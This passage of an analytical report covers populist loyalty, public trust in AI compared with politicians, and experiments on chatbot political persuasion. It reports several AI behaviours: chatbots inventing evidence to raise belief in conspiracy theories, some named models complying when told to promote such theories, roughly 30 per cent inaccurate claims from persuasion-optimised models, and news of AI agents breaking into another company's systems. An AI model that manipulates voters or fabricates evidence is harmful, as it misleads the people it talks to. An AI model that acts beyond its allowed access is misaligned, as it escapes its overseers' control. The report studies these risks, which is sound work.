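The lying candidate seemed more authentic than the honest one only to participants on his own side, and only when that side had a grievance. In the first study, these aggrieved supporters still rated the liar as slightly less considerate than the honest candidate (3.07 against 3.36), so they weren't simply excusing everything. Clinton and Trump voters from 2016 reacted similarly, though these comparisons used groups of fewer than 30.

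The researchers also surveyed 402 Americans eight days after the 2016 election about Trump's old claim that the Chinese had invented global warming to hurt American manufacturing. They told everyone the claim was false. Most Trump voters accepted this, but they were more likely than Clinton voters to see the claim as a protest against the elite. Those who saw it that way also tended to find Trump authentic.

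A dispute over campus drinking is very different from a national election, and the political scientist Diana Mutz told Scientific American that she would hesitate to generalise from hypothetical student governments. The experiment also combined the lie with an insult to feminists, so it can't show which of them impressed the participants. The grievance in the first study was mostly about one neglectful student politician. In the second study, which comes closer to distrust of institutions because the institution itself was at fault, the lie raised authenticity ratings by only half a point, compared with almost two in the first. Still, the researchers turned the effect on and off with a few sentences about who had been treated unfairly, in people who had belonged to their "side" for a few minutes, so years of real grievance could plausibly do more.

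### Donald Trump inside an existing party

Trump took many of the same steps. When he announced his candidacy on 16 June 2015, he complained about lost factory jobs, immigration, neglected veterans and crumbling airports, and said that politicians were "controlled fully by the lobbyists, by the donors, and by the special interests". At the Republican convention on 21 July 2016, he told forgotten Americans, "I am your voice", and said that he alone could fix the system. After his federal indictment in June 2023, he told supporters that the prosecutors were really after them and that he was standing in the way.

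Chávez built his movement as Venezuela's old parties were collapsing, while Trump took over a party that was in working order. In 1998 Venezuela's two established parties abandoned their own candidates days before the vote to unite behind one who might beat Chávez, but Chávez won with 56 per cent. Republican leaders disliked Trump too, but the party chooses its candidates in primaries, so he needed only to win over Republican voters. In the general election, he could then count on people who would have supported any Republican. According to exit polls, roughly nine in ten Republicans voted for him in November 2016, slightly fewer than had voted for Mitt Romney in 2012.

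Trump had a mass following from the start of the 2016 general election campaign, but much of it came from the Republican Party. Kurt Weyland's definition of populism requires mostly unorganised followers, so Trump is a less clear case than Hugo Chávez. Over time the party adapted to him. In August 2020 it resolved to support the president's agenda instead of writing a new platform.

Primaries gave Trump a way to punish disloyal Republicans, which Chávez never needed in the same form. Liz Cheney, a conservative congresswoman who had voted to impeach Trump, lost her Wyoming primary in August 2022 by 37 points. But voters loyal to Trump didn't always do what he asked. Three months earlier, Georgia Republicans had renominated Governor Brian Kemp by more than 50 points over the challenger Trump endorsed, even though Kemp had refused to help Trump overturn the 2020 result.

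The most consequential example of blaming hidden enemies was the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump lost, but surveys found that most Republicans believed he had not. Voters who think the election was stolen have no reason to reconsider their leader, because they see his defeat as another wrong the elite did to the people.

### Attachment to a dead leader

Andrews-Lee (2021) argues in *The Emergence and Revival of Charismatic Movements* that loyalty to a leader can last for decades after the leader's death. She held focus groups with followers of Perón, who died in 1974, and of Chávez, who died in 2013, and found that many still defined themselves by their bond with their movement's founder.

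In face-to-face survey experiments with 999 followers of the two movements, Andrews-Lee tested whether a new politician could revive that bond. Each participant considered a possible successor who was running for president. She varied whether the successor offered bold policies like the founder's and whether he presented himself as the founder's heir. Successors who did both strengthened followers' emotional attachment to the movement and won more support for themselves, she reports in *The Revival of Charisma*.

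The experiments covered only people who already belonged to the movements, so they show how a politician can reuse an existing bond but not how one forms. In Argentina, followers who respond to a mention of Perón may also be responding to Peronism's trade unions, provincial governors and party.

Venezuela's 2013 election offers evidence, beyond surveys, of whether loyalty to a leader transfers to his chosen successor. On 8 December 2012, before his last operation, Chávez asked Venezuelans on television to elect Nicolás Maduro if he couldn't continue. Maduro had the same party, programme and state broadcasters. He campaigned as Chávez's son and said Chávez had visited him as a small bird. Chávez had beaten Henrique Capriles by 55 per cent to 44 in October 2012. In April 2013, the official result was 50.6 per cent for Maduro and 49.1 for Capriles, who disputed it.

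About nine-tenths of Chávez's vote passed to Maduro, who had little charisma, but almost all of Chávez's winning margin disappeared. The economy may have caused part of the loss, since the government had devalued the currency again in February. According to the Tulane Stone Center's *CIPR Post-Doctoral Fellow Caitlin Andrews-Lee Publishes Two Articles*, Andrews-Lee argues that a successor's prospects depend on how he was selected, whether there is a crisis, and whether he can fit the founder's personal style of rule. Chávez chose Maduro himself, and Maduro had to answer for the crisis that followed.

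### Does loyalty survive office?

Populists in power have to answer for results. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) estimate that 15 years after a populist took office, output per head was 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They compared each country with a weighted mix of others whose economies had previously developed in a similar way. To identify the populists, they went through some 20,000 pages of academic literature and about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900, and found 51 who clearly qualified (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2024).

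Despite this record, Funke and colleagues find that populists stay in office longer on average than other leaders. Loyalty is part of the explanation, but there are at least two others. The first is that the economic damage is gradual. A shortfall of 10 per cent over 15 years is about 0.7 per cent a year, and voters can't see the richer country they would otherwise have lived in. The second is that populists tend to weaken the institutions that could remove them, as the same study finds. Chávez, for example, could stand in 2012 only because he had won a referendum in February 2009 that abolished term limits.

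Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 even though he had redesigned the electoral system in his own favour during 16 years in government. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the election by the pro-democracy campaign group D-Hub, his party Fidesz fell from 54.1 per cent of the vote in 2022 to 36.7 per cent. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3 per cent and 141 of the 199 seats, helped by an electoral system that favours the largest party. Geo News' *Magyar ends Trump-backed Orban's 16-year rule in major Hungary election upset* (2026) attributed the result to voters' weariness with economic stagnation, international isolation and oligarchs who were getting rich. Orbán warned that Tisza would drag Hungary into a war with Russia, but too few voters believed him.

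Magyar turned much of the populist frame against Orbán, presenting politics as a moral struggle between a corrupt elite and a wronged people. As a former Orbán loyalist, he could speak about the governing circle from experience. KBC's *Orbán era swept away by Péter Magyar’s Hungary election landslide* describes how he toured villages and towns for two years, rallying people against cronyism and corruption. On election night he said that Hungarians had reclaimed their country, and ETV Bharat's *Hungarian PM Orbán Concedes Defeat In A European Electoral Earthquake* (2026) quotes him telling the crowd that truth had prevailed over lies.

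Magyar used only part of this frame. He often talked about hospitals and public transport, which are problems a government can solve without defeating anyone. According to JAMnews' *Goodbye, Orbán!* (2026), he also asked that the victory belong to all Hungarians, "including those who did not vote for Tisza". That doesn't fit Jan-Werner Müller's definition of a populist. D-Hub calls his approach "democratic populism", though D-Hub is a group of campaigners looking for a model to copy. Magyar is a borderline case under Cas Mudde's definition, and nobody seems to have graded his speeches for populism. What he does in power will be better evidence than a victory speech. D-Hub itself asks how much leeway to give a government that is rapidly remaking the courts, the media and the presidency.

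Fidesz kept more of its support than its vote share suggests. Its share fell, but turnout rose to 79 per cent, and the party still won roughly three-quarters as many votes as in 2022. About one supporter in four left or stayed at home after its 16 years in power.

### The person, the party or the policy

Supporters who remain may be loyal to the party or may want its policies. The conjoint experiments support the policy explanation, but respondents didn't know the candidates. To find out whether people follow a leader they know, researchers need cases in which the leader breaks with the party or its policies.

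Because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, could use his real statements to tell some Americans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. A comparison group heard nothing about his view. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him. Conservatives became more willing to back a liberal policy when they heard that he supported it.

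This counts against the idea that his supporters only wanted conservative policies, but it doesn't show that they were loyal to Trump himself. He was by then the Republican president, so voters who trusted the party could have used his opinion as a guide to the party's. Some may have had no firm view on the issue and taken his word for it. In a separate study, *Conservatism in the Era of Trump*, Barber and Pope found distinct ideological differences between Republicans who had supported Trump consistently and those who supported him only in the general election or never did. So his most reliable supporters may have chosen him partly for his beliefs.

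In Argentina, loyalty to a leader is easier to separate from loyalty to a party or its policies. The army overthrew Perón in 1955 and banned his party, and he went into exile. His followers could expect no benefits and had nobody to vote for, so he told them to cast blank ballots in the 1957 elections, and about a quarter of voters did. In 1958 he told them to vote for Arturo Frondizi, from the rival Radical Party. Frondizi won easily, and the share of blank ballots fell to about 9 per cent. Most of Perón's followers seem to have followed both instructions. They were not obeying blindly, since Frondizi had promised the Peronists concessions, but neither party loyalty nor a simple preference for policies would have produced both results.

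The evidence from Venezuela is mixed. Andrews-Lee's analysis of Venezuelan opinion surveys found that emotional bonds with Chávez outweighed agreement with his programme and ties to his party. However, in a speech to his officials in November 2004, three months after he won a referendum on whether to remove him, Chávez recalled a pollster telling him in 2003 that he would lose if the vote were held then. He said his numbers recovered only after the government launched its health and literacy programmes that year. His speaking style, opponents and Sunday broadcasts stayed the same throughout. By his account, many of the voters who kept him in office were won over by services such as health care.

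Nobody can yet say the same about Orbán's remaining voters, because he has led Fidesz for most of its existence and has chosen its policies. An election with someone else leading the party would show whether it is true of them. Some former loyalists pressed him to leave politics after the defeat, but Fidesz elected him leader again in June 2026, as Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reported.

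## Does distrust of politicians make people prefer rule by AI?

Distrust of institutions can attach voters to a leader, as it did in Venezuela, and some recent surveys suggest that it might also attach them to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The Project, a research organisation that runs online surveys about AI around the world, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. We would expect a result like this if distrust of politicians pushes people towards AI, but the figure doesn't quite mean what it appears to mean.

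### What the 58 per cent measures

Participants in the Project's survey said how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests and rated their elected representatives separately, so this figure does not come from a direct comparison of the two. In the fourth round, held in May 2025 with about 1,050 people from 68 countries, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot and 28 per cent trusted elected officials, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

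We can't work out from those two numbers how many people trust a chatbot more than a politician. If everybody who trusted their representatives also trusted their chatbot, 30 per cent of participants trusted only the chatbot. If nobody trusted both, the share was 58 per cent. The true share is presumably in between.

The Project also asked people directly whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. About 37 per cent agreed, which is a large minority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 per cent, its research director Zarinah Agnew gives 37, and the ninth round of the survey found 36.6. The Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives 58 per cent, but this is almost certainly the figure for trust, attached to the wrong question by mistake. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people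 trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) quotes a passage from the Index with both numbers, 58 per cent for trust and 37 per cent for people who, "when asked directly", thought AI could decide better.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. If so, the rise doesn't seem to have lasted, since agreement in the ninth round was no higher than the earlier figures.

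Each round has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country. The Project recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the ninth round, 67 per cent were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes the participants as disproportionately urban and digitally engaged. It says the survey is not a nationally representative opinion poll, although the Index calls the sample representative of the globe. People who do paid tasks online are probably more used to chatbots than other people are, so the survey may well overstate trust in chatbots.

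The wording of the trust question may also favour the chatbot, which answers one person at a time. A member of parliament who acts in the best interests of a whole district will sometimes disappoint any given voter. That voter can reasonably trust her less than the chatbot to act in his interests and still not want to replace her.

### A tool, an adviser or a ruler

Trusting a chatbot, following its advice and accepting its rule are different things. If the government closes a town's hospital, a resident who asks a chatbot to explain the ministry's admission figures is trusting it as a tool. If she asks which party is most likely to reopen the hospital and votes for that party, she is taking its advice. She has not agreed in either case that an AI system should decide whether the town has a hospital, and if one decided against the town, she might have no way to vote it out.

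The ninth round of the Global Dialogues, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, asked about several kinds of involvement. Support fell steeply as the AI took over more of the decision:

| Statement about AI | Share who agreed or chose it |
|---|---|
| I would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI sent me a report on how it affects my household | 77.2% |
| I would most like an AI to help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
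| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| I would let an AI represent my arguments | 26.6% |
| Common ground that an AI identifies should be the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| I would be comfortable having an AI attend a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| I would most like an AI to make community decisions on my behalf | 3.7% |

About ten times as many people thought AI could decide better than their representatives as wanted it to decide for them. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the last question also let people choose to make the decision themselves. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them. Most of the reluctance was therefore about letting anyone else decide, and about three in ten of the few who did want to hand over the decision chose the AI.

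The survey also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One explanation, which found support in every demographic group, was that humans should make decisions because they are the ones affected. Better results alone would not persuade these people, and an earlier German study by Starke and Lünich (2020) reached a similar conclusion about AI in European Union decision-making.

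But roughly a third of participants did not rule out AI making general rules. In the 2025 rounds, 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Not ruling out AI rule-making is weaker than wanting it, and it's easy to agree with a general statement in an online survey. Still, a minority of about this size appeared across several differently worded questions.

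Nearly half of participants (48.7 per cent) also said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. The Project argues that such people want AI to strengthen their own voice, and the popularity of the household report fits that. But these figures are totals for the whole sample, so they can't show whether the people who felt ignored also wanted AI to decide. To find out, researchers have to test whether the two attitudes go together in the same people.

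### Populists and AI in Germany

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics*, surveyed 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 from an online panel designed to represent the German population. The survey preceded the release of ChatGPT, so most respondents had probably never talked to a capable chatbot. They first read a short text about AI with examples of systems that assist or replace professionals outside politics. Then they rated six uses of AI in government on a five-point scale, bearing in mind that the technology would improve.

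The six uses were routine administrative work, complex administrative work, informing decisions in ministries, assisting members of parliament, taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take, and standing for election. Support tended to fall as the AI gained authority. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support for the last two uses was very low, though about 10 per cent of respondents were still at or above the midpoint.

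König also measured what kind of democracy people wanted, using sets of statements for five ideas of it. Support for the lesser uses of AI depended on how people felt about AI in general, for example in medicine or business, and hardly at all on their idea of democracy. Ideas of democracy became important only when the question was whether AI should replace politicians. People who valued pluralism and the right to contest decisions were the most clearly opposed, and people with a populist idea of democracy were also less supportive than others. Support was higher among people who wanted politicians to give the public whatever it wants at the time, and among people who were happy to let professionals govern without bothering them.

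The populist result makes sense if populists really believe in a general will. A machine that works out the best policy from data might reach the same answer as the people, but the people would have no part in the decision. König expected populists to object for this reason.

However, his measure of populism covered only part of the frame. Its three statements all expressed the idea that politics should carry out the true and united will of the people as directly as possible. König deliberately left out anger at elites, which most populist-attitude scales include, to separate the kind of democracy people want from their opinion of current politicians. He recognised that this anger might have the opposite effect, since someone who thinks politicians are self-serving might be glad to see them replaced, even by AI.

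König did measure discontent separately, by asking about satisfaction with democracy, trust in five institutions, and whether respondents felt politicians represented them. These measures were only weakly related to support for AI. Only dissatisfaction with democracy was clearly associated with more support for replacing politicians. Low trust in institutions was too when he tested the measures one at a time, but that relationship was also weak. He concluded that people who lose faith in politics are very unlikely to call for AI as a rescuer.

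Belief in a general will was associated with less support for AI rule, while discontent with politicians was associated with slightly more support or made no difference. A populist in Cas Mudde's sense has both attitudes, and König did not test whether the combination has an effect of its own. Still, the evidence gives little support to the expectation that populists would welcome rule by AI.

König's model also explains only 16 per cent of the variation in support for replacing politicians with AI, compared with 41 per cent for using AI in administration. Surprisingly, people who wanted experts to govern were no more in favour of replacing politicians with AI than anyone else, perhaps because they were thinking of human experts.

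### Half of Europeans and a smaller parliament

König's results contrast with two well-publicised surveys by IE University in Spain. In the first, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans said they would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. In the second, published in 2021, about half supported replacing some members of parliament with AI, with support ranging from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain.

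König objects that the 2021 question combined two proposals, reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without caring much about what happened to the seats.

Italians voted in 2020 to shrink their parliament, with no AI involved, so the IE University result may partly reflect discontent with politicians rather than a wish for AI to govern. König asked only whether AI should make decisions in place of politicians, and far fewer Germans agreed.

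His survey can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because he did not ask the same sample both versions of the question. An experiment could ask one group the original question, ask another only about cutting the number of members, and ask a third only about giving seats to AI. This would be cheap and would show which proposal people were agreeing with.

### When the other party is in charge

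In the United States, distrust of the other party does seem to make AI more attractive. To test this, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set the base interest rate instead of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell people that a president of either party had chosen him.

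Respondents who read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell were more willing to hand the decision to AI than those who read that their own party's president had. Because some people will have ignored the information or already had a firm view of Powell, the researchers also estimated the effect on those whose view of him it changed. Among them, coming to see Powell as the other side's choice raised support for AI by over 45 per cent. That effect is bound to be larger than the average effect on everyone who read the information, so relying on it could easily lead people to overstate what a campaign could achieve with the same message.

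DiGiuseppe and colleagues think AI appeals to people in this position because it seems less partisan than the official it would replace. This is a plausible reason for someone who distrusts the other party to prefer AI, but it lasts only while that party is in charge. A Democrat who prefers AI to a Republican appointee may lose that preference when a Democrat takes over. This kind of distrust differs from diffuse distrust, which outlasts a change of government.

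Populists accuse all the established parties of corruption, so their followers might see every official as chosen by the other side and always find rule by AI appealing. Nobody has tested this, and König's finding that discontent hardly predicts support for AI rule counts against it.

Setting the interest rate is also an unusual decision, because unelected experts already make it, it involves a lot of data, and few voters expect a say. People may be more willing to replace a central banker with a machine than to give up their vote on schools or hospitals. The study is still a preprint.

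### Do people who distrust politicians like AI more?

In Europe, people with less political trust seem to view AI less favorably, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of politicians made people turn to AI. For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. They suggest that people use their trust in institutions as a shortcut when judging a new technology. Someone who expects the authorities to keep a technology safe has less reason to fear it.

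Koivula and colleagues presented these results as a conference poster. The results concern attitudes to AI in general, not AI making political decisions. They also come from comparing different people, so they do not show that a person who loses trust in politicians will then become less favourable to AI. Trust in politicians and favourable attitudes to AI may share a cause, such as a trusting temperament or a comfortable income.

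The Collective Intelligence Project found a different pattern when it compared regions. Participants in Asia had less confidence in government institutions and more trust in AI companies, while those in Europe leaned towards public institutions and regulation. This could mean that AI fills a gap left by distrusted governments, but regions also differ in many other ways, including how old their people are and how useful they have found AI, and a pattern between regions may not hold between people within them. The European panel is better evidence on whether a distrustful person turns to AI.

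*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, a survey of Britain and Japan by the TrustTracker research team, also found that people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines. The debate in Britain is partly about these more limited uses. The Conservative member of parliament Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting their speeches with ChatGPT, arguing that representatives should not outsource their judgment.

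### Voters who ask a chatbot

People already consult AI about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a representative survey of 2,499 people in the United Kingdom. In the week before the 2024 general election, 13 per cent of eligible voters used conversational AI to look for political information.

Fewer people let AI influence their vote. Around the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, 7 per cent of respondents, and 13 per cent of those aged 16 to 24, used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, according to the University of Strathclyde. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that around the British local elections in May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot this way and nearly 5 per cent had done so. In the Netherlands, one citizen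 in ten planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice before the 2025 election. The Dutch data protection authority warned against this because popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties.

Distrust does not seem to be the main reason people ask chatbots about politics. In a survey of 5,113 people in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Germany, reported by the Armenian news site Mitk.am, Louise Luxton and Timea Balogh of Strathclyde found that people who used chatbots for politics were more politically engaged and had more trust in traditional media. Many used AI to check claims they had already come across elsewhere, and only about 9.6 per cent said they used it because they did not trust other sources.

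About 29 per cent of respondents trusted chatbots as a source of political information, and more than 61 per cent did not. Among Germans closest to the Greens, 89 per cent trusted television and radio but only 24 per cent trusted chatbots. Some 65 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 used AI for politics, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 65 and over, but the researchers attributed much of the gap to older people's unfamiliarity with the technology.

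The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, which covers 45 markets, has similar findings about news. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news. Only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source of news. Self-described news lovers use chatbots for news more than twice as often as casual readers do.

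The report contains some evidence for the distrust explanation. People on the far left and far right are heavier users (16 and 15 per cent, against 10 per cent overall), though one of the researchers, Amy Ross Arguedas, thinks people with extreme views simply tend to be more interested in news. Using chatbots to check whether a source is reliable is also especially common where trust in news is low, as in Hungary and Romania. But checking a newspaper against a chatbot is very different from wanting the chatbot to govern.

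These surveys also help explain why the Global Dialogues found so much more trust. Someone can trust a chatbot to help with a letter or a recipe while doubting what it says about an election. Trust also varies by country. The Reuters Institute found much more trust in chatbot news in Nigeria, Kenya and India than in Britain, Germany and the United States, so a worldwide sample will give a higher figure than one from northern Europe.

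### The people who own the machine

An AI system that governed would belong to someone, and people trust AI companies much less than their chatbots. In the Global Dialogues, 55 per cent of respondents trusted chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrusted them. About 34 per cent trusted the companies that make chatbots, and 36.9 per cent distrusted those companies.

National polls in 2026 found less favourable views. In a YouGov survey reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59 per cent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 54 per cent for energy utilities and 52 per cent for arms manufacturers. Opinions varied little between supporters of different parties and varied more with how often people used AI. Among daily users, 41 per cent had a favourable view of the companies and 34 per cent an unfavourable one,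 while 76 per cent of people who never used AI had an unfavourable view. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, but people who dislike the companies are also less likely to use their products, and a single poll can't separate the two effects.

*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August 2026 Generation Lab poll for CNBC that asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 in the United States whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Distrust was 69 per cent for Sam Altman of OpenAI, 70 per cent for Elon Musk, 71 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 81 per cent for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. The title says "hate", but the poll asked only about trust. Some answers about Musk, who has been active in party politics,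 may have had little to do with AI.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. Some of the worry may fade, because the poll came after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and most respondents had followed news of calls for a slowdown. Whatever they thought of politicians, most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

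Questions like König's, about AI taking decisions in place of politicians, do not name the AI's owner. People who picture a neutral calculator may answer differently from people who picture a product of OpenAI or Meta. Naming the owner would probably lower support, because so many people distrust the companies. A survey experiment that varied the owner at random could measure the effect.

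## How persuasive is AI when it makes political appeals?

A short conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions, even though most respondents in Britain, Denmark and Germany did not trust chatbots as a source of political information. In recent experiments, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements and champion debaters. Most of the change fades within months, and researchers have mostly measured opinions on single issues rather than support for whoever is doing the persuading.

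### Measuring a change of opinion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

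An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten points or that a fifth of people moved by fifty, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The average effect across all the versions the researchers tested was 9.4 points. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about three points more.

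Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent. The most successful method used a second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model, which a campaign could run on its own computers, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

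Better instructions raised the effect by up to 27 per cent. Model size mattered less, as a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added less than half a point, but the evidence on personalisation conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study by Matz and colleagues that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive.

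### Many claims, some of them false

The model was most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence. Telling it to listen sympathetically or to recast the argument in the listener's moral terms worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using every method that worked would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

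The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this instruction on four models in an American experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13 and made little difference to the other three.

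### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could do better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared several kinds of human persuader with recent AI models. Participants in Britain discussed one of ten policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

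| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's.

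The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier finding about facts. But participants also had fewer words to read and more time to think, so this comparison can't show that the number of claims made the difference.

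The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

In these experiments, strangers typed to each other, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. Hugo Chávez, by contrast, spoke for hours on television to people who had known him for years. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could be more persuasive than a politician in those conditions.

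*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two of Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign video advertisements. In the 2026 experiment, which used newer models, chatbots were more persuasive than videos. Chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents increased support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect (5.9 points) from their earlier study. These figures measure changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with points on the 100-point scale.

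Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more capable models, but the chatbots' instructions had also changed. The earlier chatbots followed advice from canvassers' training materials, such as listening actively and building rapport, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, while the later ones wrote about 600. Since canvassing techniques did badly in the study of 19 models, some of the gain may have come from dropping them.

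### How long the change lasts

In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57 per cent of their chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks, about the same share as for the video.

Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the people who had talked to the AI or to human persuaders five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. People may talk to a chatbot many times during a campaign, which could sustain or increase the effect, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

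### Hidden plots and rigged elections

Conspiracy theories resemble half of the people-versus-elite frame because they accuse powerful people of secretly harming the public. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it.

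In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had almost the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power".

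A second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims, reversed the effect, at least immediately afterwards. That participant's belief fell to 10 per cent, and on average people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, without clearly weakening its arguments against them. Some of the effect remained because a chatbot can still mislead people by carefully selecting true claims.

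Companies' own safeguards varied. Researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points.

People were more cautious in public than in private. They drafted social media posts before and after the conversation, and arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it. Arguments for it had little effect on what they would share, even when they came to believe it more.

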